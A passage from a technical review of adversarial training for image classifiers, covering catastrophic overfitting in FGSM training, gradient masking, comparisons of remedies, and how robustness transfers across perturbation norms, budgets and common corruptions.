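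The doubling is uncertain because Mickisch and colleagues estimated the distance with DeepFool. This attack treats the network's class scores as linear near the image, moves to the nearest boundary of this approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. The distance it finds is an upper limit on the true distance, and it can be far too high for a network with threshold filters.

Tramèr and Boneh explain that a threshold filter doesn't respond to a black pixel until the pixel rises above 0.3. An L2 attack can raise a few pixels that far, but the gradient through the filter is zero at the start, so the attack can't use it to choose which pixels to raise. This is a form of gradient masking. They tested the explanation by attacking a PGD-trained MNIST network with an L2 budget of 2. The network's accuracy was 78% under PGD but 14% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted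 class. Under the strongest combination of L2 attacks, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinarily trained network.

DeepFool had the same problem in Schott and colleagues' tests. It put the median L2 distance at 9.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network and 1.2 for the plain one, which would be a 7.5-fold increase. With the best result from all their attacks, the distances were 1.4 and 1.1. PGD training had thus made the worst-case distance about four times as long in the L-infinity norm, which it was designed for, but only about a quarter longer in L2.

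Mickisch and colleagues' estimate may be less distorted than this. When DeepFool failed, they added noise to the image and tried again. They also used a dense network, in which every first-layer unit receives all 784 pixels, and trained it on batches that were half benign. Such a network may not learn single-pixel thresholds, in which case the doubling could be real. But it would then be weak evidence about the convolutional networks that He and colleagues studied.

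The same doubt applies to the factor of 1.2 for those networks, because He and colleagues obtained it with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also follows gradients. On Tramèr and Boneh's PGD-trained network, that attack did no better than PGD and left 78% of the images correctly classified.

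## Can a network become robust only along the attack direction it was trained on?

Training with a one-step attack such as FGSM can produce a network that resists that attack and almost no other, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network may not even be robust along the whole attack direction, because it may classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but wrongly after a smaller step in the same direction.

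### How the collapse unfolds

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, revived interest in one-step training. They found that FGSM training from a random starting point could match PGD training with about a tenth of the computation. They also described and named catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly disappears partway through training.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy against FGSM jumped while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. FGSM accuracy rose on both training and test images, so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training data.

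A network trained with FGSM can look very robust when tested only with FGSM. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022), an FGSM-trained network scored 78.4% against FGSM and 0.0% against 50-step PGD. A PGD-trained network scored 50.1% against FGSM and 43.9% against 50-step PGD.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by Chao Pan, follows the collapse in finer detail. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the fall took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on benign images rose from 73% to 80% over the same period. Images whose correct class had the smallest lead over the other classes tended to fail first, some more than 100 batches before the median image.

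### Right at the full step, wrong on the way there

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested shorter steps along the FGSM direction. Before the collapse, longer steps caused more errors. After it, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that. With a budget of eight levels, 20% is about 1.6 levels per pixel value.

For many images, the ray must leave the region of the correct class and re-enter it before the end of the full step. A binary search between the image and the full-step point would miss the boundary.

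To see the shape of the boundary, they plotted slices through the input space that contained both the FGSM direction and the direction in which DeepFool found the nearest boundary. In the example image shown, the boundary was much closer at epoch 15 than at epoch 10, and a region of another class had appeared between the image and the full-step point. The average L2 distance found by DeepFool across images also dropped suddenly. DeepFool gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so after the collapse the boundary was at least as close as these distances indicate.

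*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a related warning sign. As an FGSM-trained network collapsed, the changes that a multi-step attack made within a fixed L-infinity budget became much shorter in L2 length. These changes are long when the gradient keeps pointing the same way and short when it keeps turning. The drop appeared even with a two-step attack, although that attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

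### Is the full-size step to blame?

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, blame the fact that FGSM training uses only perturbations of the maximum size. The loss then places no direct constraint on the points between the image and the full step. The network can learn to classify the end point correctly while the boundary moves in between, which they call decision boundary distortion. Their remedy is to test several points along the FGSM direction and train on the smallest change that causes an error:

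$$k^* = \min\{k\in[0,1] : f(x+k\delta)\neq y\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the full FGSM change, $f$ is the classifier's prediction and $y$ is the true label.

Two results from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They restarted training just before the collapse and examined the network batch by batch. PGD accuracy reached zero while accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step was still rising. The shorter step became more harmful than the full one only later, so the distortion along the FGSM ray appeared after the network had lost its robustness. The boundary may already have been bending in other directions, since DeepFool was taking more steps to find it.

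They also trained a network with a one-step version of DeepFool, which adjusts the size of the change to each image. This network also collapsed, but more slowly, between about epochs 36 and 65. Larger changes remained more harmful than smaller ones, but the attack's own changes shrank until they were ineffective. A collapse therefore doesn't require a fixed full-size step. However, both attacks rely on a single linear approximation of the network, which can become inaccurate.

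### Why the main remedies should work

FGSM finds the worst point in the L-infinity ball if the loss is linear there. Li and Yu measure the departure from linearity as

$$\xi = \big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|,$$

the difference between the actual loss after the change and the loss that the gradient predicts. This error jumped when their FGSM-trained network collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, a multi-step method. They therefore add the error to the training loss as a penalty. Another method, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. If these gradients agree, a single step should still point the right way.

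A penalty does not guarantee stability. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubled the usual perturbation budget to 16/255, and training with the GradAlign penalty collapsed in all three runs.

Smaller steps help because a linear approximation is more accurate close to the image. With a budget of eight levels, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli avoided the collapse by taking steps of five levels or fewer. But the network then trains on a smaller set of perturbations than it is tested on.

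In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found that images with large loss gradients were the first to show a distorted loss, with its peak in the middle of the budget. Their method therefore gives these images smaller steps and the others larger ones. The average step was 10.8 levels, so the attack did not become weaker overall.

The effect of random starts is harder to explain. The attack first adds uniform noise within the budget, then takes an FGSM step and clips the total perturbation to that budget. One proposed explanation is that this makes the perturbation shorter. If the gradient's signs are independent of the noise and the step size equals the budget, half of the pixel changes have a magnitude equal to the budget, and the rest have magnitudes spread evenly between zero and the budget. The typical L2 length is then $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.82$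 times that of a plain FGSM step.

But Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli got better results when they left out the projection, which lengthens the perturbation to about 1.15 times the plain step. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training remained stable up to a budget of 11 levels instead of 8. Shorter perturbations therefore cannot fully explain why the noise helps. The noise may also help by varying the points at which the network trains, so that it cannot fit only the corners of the cube.

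Training with multi-step attacks addresses the problem most directly, because these attacks do not rely on a single linear approximation. To save time, some researchers train with FGSM, switch to PGD only when they detect a collapse, and switch back once the network recovers.

### How the remedies compare

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them under the same conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation given after ±.

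| Method | Main idea | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full step | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Stronger starting noise | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 min |
| SSAT | Kim and colleagues' smallest effective step | 84.8% | 38.3 ± 1.6% | 35 min |
| GradAlign | Gradient-alignment penalty | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
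| ELLE | Local-linearity penalty | 77.8% | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 min |
| LIET | Removes label information during training | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min |
| PGD | Multi-step attack | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step attack | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD with weight averaging and take well under half the time. This is the fairer comparison because the one-step methods also use weight averaging. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, the strongest one-step method in the table.

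Plain FGSM's score of 37.3% does not reflect the collapse, because for every method the benchmark keeps the version of the network with the highest PGD accuracy on separate validation images. When Pan later trained plain FGSM under the same protocol, it collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. The benchmark's FGSM score therefore probably comes from a network that had completed only about a fifth of its training.

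ELLE's average is also misleading. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce its mean and standard deviation. Yet under 50-step PGD it averaged 47.2% with a much smaller spread, so PGD probably missed most of the failure in the bad run. SSAT has a milder version of the same problem, scoring 52.4% under ten-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

### Three recent explanations

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that a collapsing network forgets features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They measure how much each of the network's final features contributes to each class score on attacked images, then add up the positive similarities between classes. With ten classes, this total is at most 90. In one-step training, it rose before the collapse and dropped to 2.1 after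 it. During PGD training, it fell from 25.6 to 9.0 as robustness slowly declined.

It is unclear whether this forgetting causes the collapse. Wei and colleagues report the score at only three stages of one-step training, too few to show whether the features or the robustness disappeared first. Ordinarily trained networks also have low scores, so a low score may be a symptom of poor robustness rather than its cause.

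Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden association between a pattern and a class. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation may contain information about that label. The network could learn to classify using that information instead of the image. In support of this idea, a penalty that discouraged perturbations from sharing a pattern within each class prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two architectures and two one-step methods. They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalizing these weights prevented the collapse too.

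Their test results suggest that any such clue is weak. After random-start training on CIFAR-10 collapsed, ResNet-18 correctly classified 76.6% of FGSM examples and 83.2% of images with only the random starting noise. If the FGSM step gave a strong clue to the label, it should have raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues describe the collapse as a weak-trigger version of the problem. The penalties may also work by making training more stable, whether or not a backdoor exists.

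To explain the collapse, Pan compared the network's weights from around that time with their running average, which remained robust throughout. He moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but moving to weights from after the collapse destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness to PGD. Because the training loss barely changes, training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

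The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. The benchmark's training protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every class, so the loss cannot reach zero. With the prescribed setting, the loss is about 1.44 for ideal predictions and 2.30 for uniform guessing. If Pan's measurement included label smoothing, a 7.5% change would cover a noticeable part of that range.

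Even so, the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones. This is hard to reconcile with a strong backdoor, since a useful shortcut should lower the loss. The evidence is not decisive, because Pan studied plain FGSM at 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues mainly studied other one-step methods at 16/255.

Based on his explanation, Pan proposes resetting the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than eight points. He added this remedy to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. All four runs then succeeded, with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, but four runs are too few to rule out frequent failures. The remedy fails for plain FGSM because the average weights eventually drift too, which Pan attributes to a systematic push on the weights rather than random drift. The flatness of the loss explains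 why training does not undo the damage, but it does not explain what causes the push.

### How this differs from gradient masking

Pure gradient masking hardly moves the boundary. In catastrophic overfitting, adversarial training first moves the boundary away, and the boundary then comes closer again.

The collapsed network also has masked gradients. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Accuracy against a weak attack can therefore rise just as the network loses its real robustness.

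A network that has lost its robustness to attack can still be robust in random directions. The collapsed ResNet-18 of Zhao and colleagues correctly classified 80.8% of benign images and 83.2% of images with random starting noise, but none of the images perturbed by PGD. If the noise was uniform within the budget of 16/255, as is usual for this method, it typically had an L2 length of about 2.0. This tolerance is unsurprising because the network had trained with such noise.

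An older paper, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, examined how far adversarial training moves the boundary. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the gap between an ordinary MNIST network's boundary and another network's boundary along the ordinary network's adversarial directions. The average L2 gap was 0.32 when the other network was undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained.

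The ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image. Even if the defended network's boundary was always farther away, an average change of about $1.64+0.63=2.27$ would have reached it. The attack used changes of length 5, so adversarial examples made for the ordinary network could still fool the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues interpret such transfers as a sign that adversarial training masked the gradients without moving the boundary much.

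They do not name the attack used in training, but it was probably a one-step attack, because they cite Goodfellow and colleagues for adversarial training and use the one-step fast gradient method for most of their own experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence about PGD training. He and colleagues' PGD-trained network also showed a small L2 displacement on MNIST, so such a displacement is not unique to one-step training.

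### Why PGD training mostly escapes

If the boundary moves closer in a direction that FGSM misses, PGD is much more likely to find the resulting errors because it can follow a curved loss surface. These errors raise the training loss, and the next update can correct the problem before it grows.

In Pan's measurements, the FGSM training loss hardly changed along the path from robust to collapsed weights, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell steeply. If the network had been trained against that PGD attack, the loss would probably have risen sharply along the same path and pushed the weights back.

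This protection depends on the attack having enough steps. Pan's collapsed network had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, so that attack would have revealed almost no sign of the problem during training.

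## Does the robustness carry over to other kinds and sizes of perturbation?

Adversarially trained networks are usually partly robust to perturbations outside the set that PGD searches during training, even though the training does not constrain the decision boundary there. How robust they are depends on the perturbation, and they do worse than ordinary networks on images with fog or low contrast.

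### A few pixels a lot, or all pixels a little

The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to pixel values. Take an image with 100 pixel values between 0 and 1, and three attackers who each have a budget in a different norm:

| Budget | Largest change to a single value | Largest equal change to all 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2, 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| L1, 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

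The L1 attacker can turn one pixel from black to white but can change the whole image at once only very slightly, while the L-infinity attacker can change every pixel at once by more than that but cannot turn any pixel from black to white.

Which attacker is more dangerous depends on the classifier. Suppose one linear classifier uses a single pixel with a weight of 1, and another uses all 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each. The L-infinity attacker, who can change every pixel by up to 0.1, can shift the first classifier's score by 0.1 and the second's by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. The L1 attacker, whose changes can add up to 1, can shift the first score by 1 and the second by 0.1. The L2 attacker, whose perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 1, can shift either score by 1.

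Both classifiers have flat boundaries, and an image that gets the same score from both is the same L2 distance from each boundary. Searching along uniformly random directions would therefore give the same distribution of distances for both, even though one is ten times as sensitive to L-infinity attacks.

The difference between the norms is larger on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 2,000/255 in L1. The L-infinity attacker can shift all 3,072 values by 4 levels each. The L1 attacker can shift values by a total of 2,000 levels, enough to move about eight values across the full range or every value by 0.65 levels.

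### A provable trade-off in a toy model

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ most of the time. Another $d$ weak features are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\alpha = 3$, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.054 in the direction of the label, but the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

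An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.11 in this example, can make every weak feature point to the wrong class but hardly changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can't shift thousands of weak ones enough to matter.

After the L-infinity attack, an example of class $+1$ has a strong feature that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. After the L1 attack, an example of class $-1$ looks the same. No classifier can tell the two apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. They average 50%, which is no better than guessing.

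Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The theorem proves that a trade-off can exist, but measuring its strength for images requires experiments.

### Transfer between norms

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained each wide residual network against perturbations in one norm, then attacked it in both norms on 1,000 test images. In the L1 column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all three L1 attacks.

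| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 2,000/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

Training against attacks in either norm gave some protection against attacks in the other. The L1-trained network classified 53.1% of images correctly under both kinds of attack, so the two norms conflict much less here than in the toy model.

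Protection carried over much better from L1 to L-infinity than from L-infinity to L1. One possible reason is that the L1 budget allows perturbations with a greater L2 length. Changing eight values by 250 levels each gives an L2 length of about 2.8, while the L-infinity budget allows at most 0.87. A different choice of budgets could reduce or reverse the asymmetry.

L-infinity training transfers better to L2 attacks at the usual budget of about 0.5. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255 had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.4% in L-infinity and 57.0% in L2. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 stays within the L-infinity cube used in training unless it is concentrated in relatively few pixel values.

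Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, tested this transfer in both directions with PGD. Under an L2 attack of 0.5, their L2-trained ResNet-50 scored 75% and their L-infinity-trained network 66%. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.025, or about six levels, the L2-trained network scored 54% and the L-infinity-trained network 68%. The L-infinity attack took only five steps, so a stronger attack would probably lower the last two figures.

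L-infinity training gave almost no robustness to rotating and shifting an image. When Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, their L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 9% of images correctly, compared with 5.9% for the ordinarily trained network. A network trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% correctly under those changes, but 0% under the L-infinity attack.

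### Which training choices help?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares many ways of training against a single norm. The study takes 40 networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tunes each on six small datasets, including images of aircraft, flowers, pets and satellite views. It uses every combination of three fine-tuning procedures and two training losses, which gives 1,440 models.

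All the training attacks used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, about a dozen common corruptions at medium severity, and the four attacks in AutoAttack under each of three norms. The L2 budget was 2 and the L1 budget was 75.

The score adds up accuracy over six datasets and five test conditions, so a perfect model would get 30. The table gives the best score for each kind of model. Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs and updated all weights, except in the two rows on shorter or partial training.

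| Kind of model | Best score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 19.8 | 66% |
| Attention-based | 18.1 | 60% |
| Standard adversarial training loss | 16.8 | 56% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 16.6 | 55% |
| Medium size (25–30 million parameters) | 16.5 | 55% |
| Small size (5–10 million parameters) | 15.8 | 53% |
| Only the final layer trained | about 9 | about 30% |
| All weights trained, but for 5 epochs | 7.7 | 26% |

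The best model was a large convolutional network, pretrained in the ordinary way on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet. Its training loss was TRADES, which rewards correct predictions on benign images and penalizes any difference between its predictions on an image and on the attacked version. With the standard adversarial loss, the same network scored 16.0.

TRADES beat the standard loss on 34 of the 40 pretrained networks, with an average score of 12.6 compared with 10.1. The length of training mattered even more. The best score was 7.7 after 5 epochs and 19.8 after 50, which is about 2.6 times as high, although the paper describes it as 61% higher.

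Adversarial pretraining helped most when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer. In those settings, models with adversarial pretraining took the top three places. After full fine-tuning, the best such model ranked only ninth.

A higher score does not necessarily mean better transfer, because two of the five conditions are clean images and the L-infinity attack used in training, and the paper reports no separate average accuracy for L1 or L2. But models that ranked high in one condition tended to rank high in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. On the Caltech101 and satellite datasets, the best model exceeded 80% accuracy in every condition, including the two norms it had not been trained on.

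The L1 test was also relatively mild. These images have 150,528 values, so a budget of 75 can move about 0.05% of them across their full range. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 budget on CIFAR-10 could do the same to about 0.26% of an image's values.

### Larger and smaller budgets

An attacker can also keep the same norm and change the budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, used PGD to train a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of several L-infinity budgets, then tested every network at all of those budgets with 20-step PGD. The table gives budgets in units of 1/255.

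| Training budget | Clean | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Each network does best at or near its own training budget. The only exception in the table is at 4 levels, where the network trained at 8 does better by 0.2 points. The exceptions on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a larger network were also small, at most 1.6 points.

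Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalizes poorly to others, but the table supports a milder conclusion. Training at a budget of 1 level raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5% against an attack eight times as large. At a test budget of 2 levels, the accuracies of the four adversarially trained networks were within four percentage points of one another.

The robustness also declines gradually beyond the training budget. The network trained at 4 levels had an accuracy of 65.5% against attacks of that size, then 58.2%, 50.6%, 43.3% and 36.6% at 5, 6, 7 and 8 levels. On MNIST, by contrast, thresholding made the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network drop sharply just above the training budget.

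Much of the pattern comes from differences in clean accuracy. Under a 1-level attack, the network trained at 8 levels has the lowest accuracy of the four adversarially trained networks, but it keeps 95.5% of its correct clean predictions, compared with 93.2% for the network trained at 1 level. The network trained at 8 levels keeps the largest share at every test budget.

Training with a large budget therefore reduces the number of images that the network classifies correctly, but does not seem to bring the boundary closer to the images it still classifies correctly. These are probably easier on average, which would explain part of the network's advantage.

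### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

Common corruptions such as blur and fog often change an image by far more than any usual perturbation budget. If an image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 64 levels, halving its contrast changes them by typically 32 levels, four times the L-infinity budget of 8. Such corruptions also follow a few particular directions, unlike the random pixel noise on which adversarial training helped.

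Besides noise, Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks on the other corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with these average accuracies:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
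| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |

Excluding Gaussian noise, PGD training raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 76.3% to 80.9%, but it lowered accuracy substantially on fog and contrast. At the mildest level of each, PGD training lowered accuracy by about eight points, roughly as much as on clean images. At the most severe level, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog.

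In 2019, Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Coarse waves carry the layout of light and dark areas, and fine ones carry texture and sharp edges. Natural images have most of their energy in the coarse waves, while random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly across coarse and fine waves, so noise obscures the fine waves first.

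On this account, a network trained on noise or attacks learns to rely on the coarse waves. It should handle corruptions that damage fine detail better, and fog worse, because fog adds a smooth pattern across the whole image.

Several of Ford and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The largest gains in the table are on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine detail. Training on Gaussian noise should also lower accuracy on fog and contrast changes, as adversarial training does, and it did. A network trained on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1 scored 38.0% on the most severe fog and 19.4% on the most severe contrast change, both lower than the PGD-trained network's scores.

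The brightness result fits this pattern less well. Brightening an image evenly is the coarsest change possible, yet the PGD-trained network still reaches 87.1% accuracy, which is probably close to its accuracy on clean images, judging by its results on the mildest corruptions.

Contrast is also a doubtful case, because lowering it weakens coarse and fine waves by the same proportion. A simpler explanation might be that PGD training teaches a network to ignore differences of a few levels. If an object differs from its background by 40 levels, cutting the contrast to a tenth leaves a difference of 4, well within the budget of 8. Ford and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the one based on frequency.

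Robustness from training on visible changes can be just as specific. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The robustness carried over to patterns with a new structure but not to new colours. This training did not use gradients to find perturbations, so the result is only indirect evidence about PGD training.

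### Training on several perturbation types

When robustness to one kind of perturbation doesn't carry over to others, the obvious remedy is to train on every kind that matters. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in both the L-infinity and L1 norms and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 65.7% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks and 62.5% under L1 attacks, about five and four points below the networks trained on only one of those attacks. It classified 61.1% correctly under both, eight points more than the network trained only on L1 attacks.

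The network classified all of its attacked training images correctly, so it had enough capacity to fit both kinds of attack, but what it learned did not fully carry over to new images.

Training one network to resist several kinds of perturbation was harder on MNIST. Separate networks reached 91.1% accuracy in L-infinity, 78.5% in L1 and 71.8% in L2, but the best single network reached only 52.4% against all three, partly because it learned thresholds that masked the gradients the L1 and L2 training attacks needed.

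An attacker can also mix types of perturbation. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between an L-infinity change and a rotation or shift, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They proved that for a linear classifier, such a mixture of norms is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone.

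The computation this training requires grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity attack took 10 steps and the L1 attack 20, so training on both required three times as many attack steps as training on L-infinity alone.

Wang and colleagues' method, Generalist, trains a separate copy of the network for each task and keeps a running average of the copies' weights. From time to time, every copy restarts from this average, which also serves as the final network. The final network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, but training on two norms requires two ten-step attacks per image instead of one. The table compares Generalist with earlier methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack.

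| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of the losses in both norms | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| RAMP | 82.0% | 48.3% | 55.6% |
| Generalist, both norms | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |

Generalist has the highest clean and L2 accuracy. Wang and colleagues also rank it first for what they call union robustness, calculated as the average of the two robust accuracies. But the share of images classified correctly under both attacks cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies, which is 46.2% for Generalist and 48.3% for RAMP. RAMP might therefore be better on this network against an attacker who can choose the norm. On a larger network, Generalist led in both norms, with 53.3% and 68.1%.

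Some of the improvement over PGD may come from weight averaging rather than from training on a second norm. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging alone added about six points to PGD training. On ImageNet, Generalist improved a ResNet-50 by only 0.9 points in L-infinity and 1.7 in L2.

Covering several budgets in one norm takes less computation, because each training image needs only one attack, at a budget drawn at random. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained this way, averaged 71.2% accuracy over the five test budgets, slightly above the 70.6% of the best network trained with a fixed budget. Adding a small module that adjusts the network to a stated budget, and makes it 4.6% larger, raised the average to 74.7%, but only when they gave the network the attack's budget as an input.

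A defender rarely knows the size of the perturbation, but with the module permanently set to 8 levels, the average was still 73.1%. The method was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, where the larger of the two networks scored 21.8% at 8 levels, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that budget.

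## How many directions still lead to a nearby boundary after adversarial training?

The worst-case distance describes only one direction. Two images can both be 0.5 from the boundary even if the boundary is close to the first in only one direction and close to the second in hundreds of orthogonal directions. Moving the boundary away in one direction protects the first image, but an attacker can still use another direction from the second. Robust accuracy does not distinguish between them, because one such direction is enough to make an image count as vulnerable.

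If a direction crosses the boundary before the change reaches the attacker's size limit, infinitely many nearby directions do too, so researchers count only directions that are perpendicular to each other. The count still depends on the size limit.

### Directions that lean towards the gradient

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made an early count in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They treat the loss as linear near the image, so that a change $r$ raises it by $r\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. If the network makes an error once the loss has risen by $\gamma$, a change of length $\varepsilon$ succeeds when its cosine with the gradient is at least

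$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can succeed. The directions reach this limit when they all make the same angle with the gradient. For example, the three edges that meet at the corner of a cube each make an angle of about 55 degrees with the cube's diagonal.

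For a flat boundary at distance $r$, the limit on the number of directions is $(\varepsilon/r)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the length of the allowed change, so doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples the limit. The count is therefore largely another measure of how long the allowed change is compared with the worst-case distance.

Tramèr and colleagues used changes of L2 length 5 and found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions per image on a fully connected MNIST network, with over 200 for the most vulnerable images. They found 15 on a convolutional network. A flat boundary at distance 0.75 would also give 44 directions, so the count does not imply that the boundary has an unusual shape. A length of 5 is also large for MNIST, where a typical image has an L2 length of about 9.

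The number of directions found depends heavily on the search method. On the fully connected network, a method that stays within the region where the network is exactly linear found 2.6 directions on average, and a method based on second derivatives of the loss found only one.

Paiton and colleagues argue that in this experiment, as in that of He and colleagues, clipping pixel values meant the directions were no longer at right angles to each other. The clipped directions may still be distinct, but they overlap, so 44 is too high a count of the independent ways to reach the boundary. The networks also had ordinary training, so these counts do not show how many directions still lead to a nearby boundary after adversarial training.

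### Directions found one at a time

Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest adversarial change, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. If the boundary were flat, the search would soon run out of directions, because the first would point straight at the boundary and every direction perpendicular to that one would run parallel to the boundary. With nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, the search would find at most nine directions, provided that it was exact and the limits on pixel values did not interfere.

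On CIFAR-10, the search reached its limit of 50 directions for all 100 test images, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The boundary around these images is therefore not just a few flat pieces.

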